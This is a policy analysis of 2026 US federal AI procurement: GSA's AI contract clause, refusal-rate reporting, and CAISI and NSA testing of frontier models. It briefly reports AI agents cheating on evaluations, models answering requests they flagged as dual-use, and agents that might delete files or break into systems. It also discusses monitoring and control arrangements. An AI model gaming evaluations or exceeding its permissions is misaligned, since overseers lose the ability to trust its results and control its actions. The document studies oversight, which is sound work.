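The clause also takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, including terms that users accept by clicking, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Precedence does not by itself belong to any of the four kinds, because its effect depends on the rest of the clause. In March, it would have overridden any usage policy that forbade a lawful government use. Without the broad licence, a developer's ban on writing malicious software seems to conflict with nothing in the clause and probably stands.

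The duty on factual answers is the only one of these terms that expressly concerns how a developer designs and trains its model. The contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty, as in the truth-seeking principle of the 2025 order on "woke AI". This is a narrow alignment requirement, because a model could meet it while giving accurate instructions for an attack.

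The right to run assessments is broader. It covers bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses. Agencies can test the system as their own staff use it, which matters because a developer's demonstration may run with different filters or instructions. GSA's March draft required the contractor to provide tools for automated testing, but the final text requires only best efforts to do so (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). The March draft also let the government keep its test questions secret. Agencies don't have to run assessments, and those without technical staff would need an evaluator such as CAISI.

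For AI agents, the contractor must supply a summary of recorded steps, such as which sources the system consulted and which model handled a task. The duty applies only to functions that the system performs and records. GSA cautions that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An agency could use the summary to learn that an agent deleted a file, but would need other evidence to explain why.

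### Developers that never touch government data

The June draft would have imposed duties on every company in a model's supply chain, including developers with no government contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The final clause binds a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or otherwise handles government data.

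This limit makes sense for a data requirement, since a company that never receives the data cannot leak it, but it fits an alignment requirement badly. If an integrator downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer knows how it trained the model and which dangerous requests the model tends to answer, but has no duty to tell anyone because it never sees government data. The same could happen with a closed model if a cloud company hosts it without giving the developer access to customers' data.

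The final clause sorts publicly available AI into three groups:

- A fully open model has public architecture, parameters, code and datasets, including the data used for training.
- An open-weight model has public parameters, but its training code and data remain private.
- An open component is open-source software that anyone may study, change and redistribute.

Contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control terms down to suppliers of fully open models or open components, but this exception does not cover open-weight models. GSA may have drawn the distinction because of a risk it asked commenters about in June, that changes to a model could covertly affect the government's data or decisions. Outside experts can search published training data for signs of tampering, but they can learn much less from the parameters alone. Few widely used open models come with all their training data,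 so the exception probably helps few of them.

### When an update weakens refusals

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to a civilian agency under a new GSA contract. The developer tests the chatbot on a set of 1,000 dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and it refuses 980. The developer then installs an update, and ten days later its staff find that the new version refuses only 930 of the same requests.

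As the contractor, the developer must report the change within seven calendar days of identifying the problem, so its notice could reach the agency 17 days after the update. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the developer evaluated it and any harm found. If the developer never runs the test, it identifies nothing and the seven days never begin, so a careless company could have fewer reports to make than a careful one.

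The developer might also dispute that the change is material, since the refusal rate fell only from 98 to 93 percent, even though the number of dangerous answers rose from 20 to 70. The wording that Will quotes includes no threshold or test. An agency could fix this in its own order by specifying a set of requests and treating any fall of more than two percentage points in the refusal rate as material. If each agency chose a different set, the developer would face the duplicated costs that a common clause should avoid. GSA could prevent this by adding a standard measure when it turns the deviation into a formal rule.

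It is also unclear how many customers the developer must tell. The March draft used the same seven-day period and required notice to "the Government", which it defined as any entity entitled to buy through GSA. For some other notices, it named the contracting officer responsible for the order as the recipient. A developer with forty agency customers might read the duty as requiring one message to GSA or one to each agency. None of the published accounts of the final clause mentions a duty to tell CAISI or the public.

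The agency could find the problem itself if it had access to both versions. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to provide both for at least 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one. With 100 test requests, the agency would expect about 2 dangerous answers from the old version and 7 from the new, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 500 requests, it would expect about 10 and 35, which would be very unlikely to differ by chance alone.

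This period may place little burden on established developers. Zava reports that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring one of its Claude models in November 2026 and recommended a successor. But an advance test helps only if the contractor treats the update as a replacement. A developer that adjusts a model without changing its name might argue that it has not replaced it, and the agency would then depend on the seven-day notice.

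Once the agency learns of the change, it can suspend use of the chatbot immediately. It can also run more tests, ask for documents or keep using the old version while that remains available. Terminating the contract for cause would be harder, because the developer did not promise a particular refusal rate. If it reported the change on time, it may have complied fully while selling a more dangerous model. The agency could still terminate the contract for convenience. If the developer hid the result, the agency would have a much stronger case for termination for cause, since failing to report it would probably violate the clause.

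An integrator between the agency and the developer would make discovery less likely. As the contractor, the integrator must give the notice, but it might not test the model on dangerous requests, and a developer that handles no government data need not warn it. When an outside provider retires a model, the integrator must tell the agency within five business days of hearing about it and make best efforts to provide the successor. This requirement would not help if the model's behaviour changed without an announcement.

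An agency might even welcome the update, since officials who find a model too cautious may see fewer refusals as an improvement. The clause lets them keep using the model.

### Comments that changed the text

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, and several of its changes match specific requests. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the government could come to own a company's existing material whenever a model used it in an answer. It asked GSA to protect material that a contractor develops independently after winning a contract, and to exclude a contractor's own content from the outputs the government owns. GSA made both changes and, as the Coalition had also requested, exempted AI that contractors use only internally, for instance to draft their own reports.

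A less obvious change concerns what an agency reveals by using a model. GSA's drafts let contractors treat technical records as their own unless the records contained "government usage context", a phrase GSA had not defined. Hickok argued that this left unclear which data the government's protections covered. For example, if an agency's questions about one country suddenly tripled, the records together could reveal that the agency was preparing an operation, even if no single record was secret. The final definition closely resembles a test Tillipman proposed at GSA's listening session in July. It covers records that, alone or together, exist because of government use and reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities.

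Companies disagreed about who should bear the clause's duties. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to limit the clause to companies that develop language models, because companies that build services on those models would probably be unable to comply. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and releases open models, argued the opposite. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer. Each proposal would have moved duties away from the companies behind it. GSA's final text is closer to Nvidia's position.

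It would have been better for safety to divide the duties, so that companies handling the data would have to protect it and developers would have to report changes in their models' behaviour whether or not they handled data. PSC (2026), a trade association for federal contractors, had called the June flowdown unworkable for developers of open-weight models. That objection is reasonable, since these developers may not know who has downloaded their models. It applies much less to a frontier developer that sells access through a few cloud companies and could warn each of them.

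### Objections that remain

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the "unbiased AI principles" and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA then removed most references to the principles. Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" and said the change reflects how unworkable the requirement is, both technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). GSA could not drop the principles entirely because the 2025 order and OMB's M-26-04 still bind agencies. Contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request.

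Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects to assessments of "unsolicited ideological content". She fears that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and then refuse to work with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology also thinks the clause leaves some room for such pressure, though less than the earlier drafts did.

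Because the final clause no longer requires neutrality, a contractor could argue that a poor score on ideology does not by itself prove a violation, but this would protect it only against termination for cause. An agency can now suspend use at any time, and under token pricing a contractor earns nothing from a suspended product. McSherry's concern is therefore more serious than the softer wording suggests. GSA could reduce the risk by requiring a written reason for any suspension longer than a few days, which would still let an agency stop a dangerous model immediately.

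The final clause only partly resolves the Coalition's complaint about intermediaries. The Coalition had asked GSA to protect a contractor from liability when a model's developer refuses to disclose information or change its standard terms. The clause requires a contractor to use best efforts in selecting and overseeing subcontractors, document its checks on them, and obtain signed statements from them. A reseller that asked a developer for the right documents and kept a record of the refusal would have some defence, but the prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. Full protection would have let it sell a model about which it could learn almost nothing.

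PSC also asked for a phased start. GSA gave contractors three weeks between publication and the effective date, although the main terms had been public since June. Palantir had wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, acknowledged many improvements but thought several provisions could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

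### Which purchases the clause covers

The clause binds GSA's contracting staff and is meant for contracts that the whole government can order from. Alston & Bird lists the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's other government-wide contracts and OASIS+, a group of contracts for professional services. If GSA has put the clause into one of these contracts, an agency that orders from that contract gets the clause without drafting anything.

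| Purchase | Does the clause apply? |
|---|---|
| A new GSA contract for a chatbot, from October 19, 2026 | Yes |
| An order under an older GSA contract | Only if the parties add the clause |
| A GSA solicitation already open on October 19 | The contracting officer decides |
| A Department of Defense order from a GSA contract | Yes, if that contract contains the clause |
| The Department of Defense's own contracts | No, unless an officer adds similar terms |
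| An other transaction agreement | No, unless the parties negotiate similar terms |
| Another civilian agency's own contract | No; that agency's rules apply |
| A contractor's internal use of AI | Generally no |

Contracts signed before October 19 are a large gap in the clause's coverage. Under GSA's general rules for deviations, set out in April (GSA, 2026), changes apply to new solicitations and contracts, and contracting officers decide whether to apply them to contracts already awarded. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule through Refresh 34 on November 6, but no public notice appears to confirm that the update went ahead. Zava wrote on November 27 that the clause had taken effect on October 19 but did not mention the Schedule update. Until GSA adds the clause to existing Schedule contracts, an agency could order a frontier model through them without any of these terms.

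The same uncertainty affects OneGov. GSA announced its new agreement with Anthropic on October 27, eight days after the clause took effect, but Wilkinson reports only the pricing terms. If GSA wrote the discount into an older Schedule contract, the clause would not apply automatically. OpenAI's September 10 agreement predates the clause's final text. Every agency can order under these two agreements, so how widely the clause applies in practice depends heavily on whether GSA adds it to them.

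GSA's supplement doesn't govern the Defense Department's own purchases. Since February 1, 2026, DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39* has required the department's contracting officers to use the revised FAR text on information technology together with the department's own supplement. A developer could therefore have to warn a civilian agency that its model refuses fewer dangerous requests while negotiating with the Defense Department over "any lawful use".

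Even within a covered contract, whether the clause applies can change with how an agency uses the product. The clause does not apply if the agency does not require the language model, does not use it and sends it no government data. It would therefore not apply to the chatbot that a vendor added, unasked, to the building-maintenance software described earlier, as long as GSA's staff ignored it. But the duties could begin if staff later started asking the chatbot about maintenance records. No one would have to sign a new document, so both sides might fail to notice the change.

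GSA has promised a formal rulemaking on the clause with another round of comments, but by early October it had not announced any dates.

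## Government testing of frontier models and its link to contracts, 2024 to 2026

GSA's new clause lets agencies test the language models they buy, but few agencies have the staff to do it. A shared tester could examine each model once and give every agency the results. By late 2026, CAISI, in the Department of Commerce, and the NSA, in the Department of Defense, had taken on parts of that work. Developers participate voluntarily, and none of the published contract terms described so far makes a sale depend on the results.

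### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated those agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, and on May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI. All five developers let the government evaluate models before and after release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations when it added the new agreements, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

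If that count goes back to August 2024, CAISI averaged about two evaluations a month. The NSA's computer evaluation centre completed far fewer a month around 1990, but it awarded formal ratings, while CAISI's agreements provide for information sharing and voluntary improvements by the developer.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This helps evaluators tell whether a model that refuses to explain how to attack a power grid can't do so or is blocked by its safeguards. Agencies buy the version with the safeguards in place, so they need a separate test of that version to learn whether the safeguards work. Experts from across government join some evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce, so agencies that buy AI could in principle ask for such tests.

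The range of risks under study has narrowed. The 2024 agreements provided for research "across a range of risk areas". CAISI, which adopted the name CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, now concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

On October 28, 2026, the testing company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that measures models' behaviour as well as their capability. Scale developed it with CAISI under a research agreement from February 2025. DualChem asks realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends, whereas earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it.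 The models were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent.

The models' pattern of refusals was more troubling. Scale's researchers expected a model to refuse more often when it rated a question as high in risk and low in benefit, but they found no such relationship. Models usually answered even after identifying a question as possibly dual-use. A measure of this kind could help fill the gap in GSA's clause, which does not define when a weaker refusal rate is serious enough to report. The buyer would have to compare the model's responses with experts' ratings of each question rather than just count refusals, because many of these questions deserve an answer.

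Tillipman says CAISI lacks sufficient resources and statutory backing. The current administration changed CAISI's name, and without a statute, an administration can change its mission just as easily. A contract that required a CAISI evaluation would depend on an office that might stop offering it.

### What a shared tester can do for many buyers

CAISI's March 2026 agreement with GSA is the most direct link between federal testing and federal buying. CAISI will help GSA and its partner agencies develop ways to evaluate performance, security and functionality in real tasks on USAi, GSA's shared AI platform, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The work includes guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA promises checklists that other agencies can use, and expects less duplicated effort.

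The two agencies' announcements describe methods and tools but do not mention giving contracting officers the results of CAISI's tests on unreleased models. An agency could therefore receive good advice on how to test a model for weapons risks without learning that CAISI had already done so.

More than 25 agencies were using USAi in June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). Whether one tester can serve them all depends on what it tests. If each of the five developers releases a new version every two months, a tester that checks every version for dangerous capabilities would do 30 evaluations a year, or 2.5 a month, however many agencies use the results. That is only slightly above CAISI's apparent pace.

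If 25 agencies each wanted five models tested on three of their own tasks, that would require 375 tests. Another 16 agencies would raise the total to 615, not counting retests when developers update their models. A central office running all these tests would soon have a queue like the one at the NSA centre. It makes more sense for CAISI to test each model's general risks and for agencies to test their own uses with CAISI's methods.

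NIST has begun to publish some of the testing methods. It says its draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives a user, is open for comment until February 22, 2027. In July, NIST also announced a separate platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

### The NSA's authority under Executive Order 14409

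On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the main decision about frontier models to the NSA. The order sets out this process:

1. Officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified benchmarks for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold for concern. They consult other officials, including NIST's director.
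2. The NSA director, after consulting several other officials, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold.
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, whose early access is supposed to help protect critical infrastructure.

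The order states that nothing in this process authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. Tillipman writes that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May, hours before it was due to begin, after technology leaders objected by phone. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that cut the access period from 90 days to 30.

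A covered model is one whose cyber abilities the NSA considers strong enough to need special handling; the designation does not mean that the model has passed a safety test. The NSA director can designate a model without a request from its developer, because the order does not require one. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see why its model crossed the threshold.

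### From the August framework to December 2026

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House classified the benchmarks and thresholds and declined to publish the framework itself, although it was not classified. At least three of the companies it concerns, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had reviewed a draft.

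At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Federal agencies soon faced a lawsuit amid complaints about the secrecy, which the advocacy group Protect Democracy also criticised (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). There seem to be no later reports of its release, so it was probably still unpublished in early December.

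On September 29 the White House published an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the executive branch's vocabulary. Agencies don't have to revise existing contracts, and the current legal definition of AI still applies. But Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. That definition could eventually change which products fall under AI contract rules.

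The leaders of six technology companies signed an accord with the White House at about the same time. It makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology. According to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Executive Order, Industry Accord*, the companies committed to four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical threats and on stopping models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways;
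- an internal team that confirms the controls work and that the company corrects problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the safeguards function as intended;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the internal and outside reports and makes sure the company fixes what they identify.

These commitments address alignment more directly than the NSA's benchmarks do, but they do not give an agency that buys a model a right to the auditor's report. The agency would need a contract term for that, which should be easy to obtain. A developer that has already promised to pay for an audit would spend little more to show a customer the findings, so even one medium-sized agency could meet the leverage condition. A false statement in such a contract could also expose the company to liability under the False Claims Act, whereas breaking the accord alone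 would not.

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The announcement did not publicly settle how CAISI and the NSA would divide their work. The table shows the arrangements at the start of December.

| Arrangement | What it examines | What the public can see | Link to contracts |
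|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks | The developers' names and some assessments | None in the agreements as announced |
| CAISI's work for GSA | Performance, security and functionality in federal tasks | The aims, with guidelines promised | Supports buying through USAi |
| Executive Order 14409 framework | Advanced cyber capabilities | The order, but not the framework or threshold | None stated in the order |
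| Industry accord | Developers' own controls, including those for alignment | The signed accord | None unless an agency writes one |

CAISI has continued at least some of its public reporting. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing assessments while they carried out the order. CAISI has since published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, and NIST carries an item on its successor, released in August. Federal agencies are unlikely to buy either model and would gain more from assessments of the American models they already use.

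### Three routes from voluntary testing to a sales condition

Tillipman argues that the government can make this testing compulsory for its suppliers without requiring a licence. The order's disclaimer covers developing and releasing models. It does not stop an agency from choosing what to buy, and a developer that refused testing could still sell to private customers. The table lists her three routes alongside the obstacles that earlier federal mandates faced.

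| Route | How testing would become a condition | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress makes it a condition of federal purchases, as it did for accessible technology | Congress may never act |
| Formal executive action | A presidential order leads to an OMB memorandum, a FAR clause or a class deviation | Courts disagree about how far the Procurement Act reaches |
| Single purchases | An office gives credit for participation when it compares bids, or a prime contractor demands it from suppliers | Offices may ask for different things, and few outsiders will notice |

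Under the last route, a contracting officer could also consider participation in testing when deciding whether a company is "responsible", meaning able to perform the contract. Tillipman expects agencies to favour tested models even if nobody tells them to. Most agencies cannot judge a model's cyber abilities themselves, and officials do not want to have chosen a model that later causes a major incident. Trump also ordered CISA to help agencies, local governments and operators such as rural hospitals get access to covered models where appropriate. This could give developers a sales channel tied to the designation.

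Fragmented contracting would be less of a problem for a testing requirement than it was for the clauses on unbiased AI, because a developer could go through the federal testing process once and send every office the same proof. Testing costs would multiply only if offices began to add their own tests.

Such a condition would at first require little more of the five developers that already work with CAISI. Its main effect would be to discourage them from leaving, since a developer that withdrew would lose points in every contract competition that counted participation. A smaller company, or one that releases open-weight models, might have to arrange access for the first time.

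Participation is also a weak basis for rewarding developers, because a developer can complete the NSA's process with a model that has dangerous abilities and simply receive a label recording those abilities. A buyer that wants a safer product would have to ask what the developer did about the findings. It could, for instance, require the developer to show that the safeguards in the version on sale block the attacks the unprotected version could carry out.

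Tillipman, writing in June 2026, did not name a solicitation that already required the testing. The closest published terms do not require developers to submit models to CAISI or the NSA. GSA's clause lets agencies run their own assessments, the Department of Energy can ask for information on adversarial testing, and the Defense Department's 2025 agreements require developers to forecast risks. A classified solicitation or the redacted parts of an agreement could contain a submission requirement. TechTarget has suggested that participation may become an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts, but it did not report a case.

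The companies' behaviour fits Tillipman's argument but does not prove it. OpenAI said within days that it would comply with the June order, and Anthropic called the order "an important step". Both wanted federal business and had seen what happened to Anthropic after it refused the Pentagon's terms. But they also had an interest in shaping a voluntary system before Congress or a later president imposed a mandatory one.

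### NSPM-11 and the threat to end contracts

A few days after signing the June order, Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that uses contracts more openly. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. Tillipman notes that this includes contracts on which such a company is a subcontractor.

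This requirement concerns how a company behaves, unlike a testing requirement. A developer could submit every model on time, pass every evaluation and still lose its contracts because officials objected to its conduct. The reference to subcontractors extends the risk to integrators, which might drop a developer's model to protect their own contracts, as some did with Claude in early 2026.

The words "where lawful" limit the threat, since Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic shows that a court may intervene when officials punish a company for public criticism. "A pattern of conduct" also suggests that a single disagreement over terms would not be enough. But a developer cannot easily tell what compliance requires when the standard is its general conduct, and it may give way on matters that no contract mentions. Officials could use the memorandum to strengthen safety testing by treating a refusal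 to be tested as such conduct, but they could just as readily use it against a developer that keeps its safeguards.

### Secret standards and one powerful tester

Tillipman accepts that the test questions should stay secret but objects to secrecy about the standard. A company that loses a contract can challenge the published terms of the solicitation, but perhaps not the classified benchmark behind its rating. If the benchmark is wrong, nobody outside the process can show it.

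The government could publish much more without revealing the test itself. DualChem discloses its size, its subjects, how experts reviewed the questions and the models' overall results, but withholds the data. The NSA has a stronger case for hiding its exact threshold, because publishing it might show an adversary what American officials fear most. That concern does not explain why the White House withheld an unclassified framework.

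The NSA helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu warns that no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. The NSA also benefits directly from early access to models that are good at finding software flaws, because it uses such flaws to gather intelligence. A developer in a dispute with the Department of Defense, as Anthropic is, would be giving its unreleased model to an agency within that department.

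Using a single tester also creates a security risk, because an office that holds several developers' strongest models, sometimes without safeguards, would be an attractive target for spies and thieves. But splitting the work among five testers would create five targets, and the NSA has experience with classified cyber threats that no civilian office can match.

### What cyber tests leave out

The benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 measure what a model can do to computer systems, which may differ from what it tends to do. A highly capable model could become a covered model even if it reliably refuses to attack a hospital's network. A weaker model that might delete an agency's files because it misread an instruction probably would not be covered, although it might cause an ordinary federal office more trouble.

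Capability tests still help officials decide which models to check most closely for alignment. If a model can't break into a well-defended system, it matters less whether it would try, so officials can focus on the models that can. For those models, they need evidence about behaviour, such as whether the model stays within its permissions during a long task and stops when a person tells it to.

CAISI is better placed to collect that evidence. Its DualChem work already compares what models recognise about a request with what they then do. Its research blog has also covered AI agents cheating on evaluations, which affects any test of alignment because a model that gets around the task can score well by behaving badly. But CAISI's official focus on demonstrable national security risks leaves out much of what a civilian agency would want to know, such as whether a model discloses its errors to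 a benefits officer.

### Proposals for shared testing

Tillipman proposes central standards, with testing divided among accredited outside assessors. CAISI would publish a common method, which the assessors would apply in secure facilities. The NSA would contribute what it knows about threats in a classified annex but would no longer control the designation. Congress would give CAISI the money and legal authority it lacks. FedRAMP is her main model for central assurance.

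The shortage of assessors that delayed CMMC is less of a danger for frontier model testing, because only a handful of developers build these models. Finding assessors with the right skills is harder. An assessor can learn to check security requirements from a published list, but there is no settled list of requirements for a model's dispositions, and the people best able to write one often work for the developers.

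A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would use federally funded research and development centres, which are independent organisations that work mainly for government sponsors. It names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Federal officials would still make the final decision. The proposal also asks NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or power company could see why it did or didn't qualify for early access.

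The centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government. Every centre the proposal names already holds Defense Department contracts, and a centre might hesitate to report that its sponsor's benchmark was poor. This matters less if CAISI publishes the method, because other experts could check the reasoning even without seeing the test questions. The assessments would also take time, which is a constraint when the government has a model for at most 30 days.

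Agencies could use shared testing before Congress acts. GSA could ask each developer for permission to show contracting officers a short summary of CAISI's findings, stating the exact model version, the risks tested and whether the safeguards were on. It could then make that permission a term of its next OneGov agreements. The developers have already allowed the tests, so their remaining risk is losing a sale because of a bad result.
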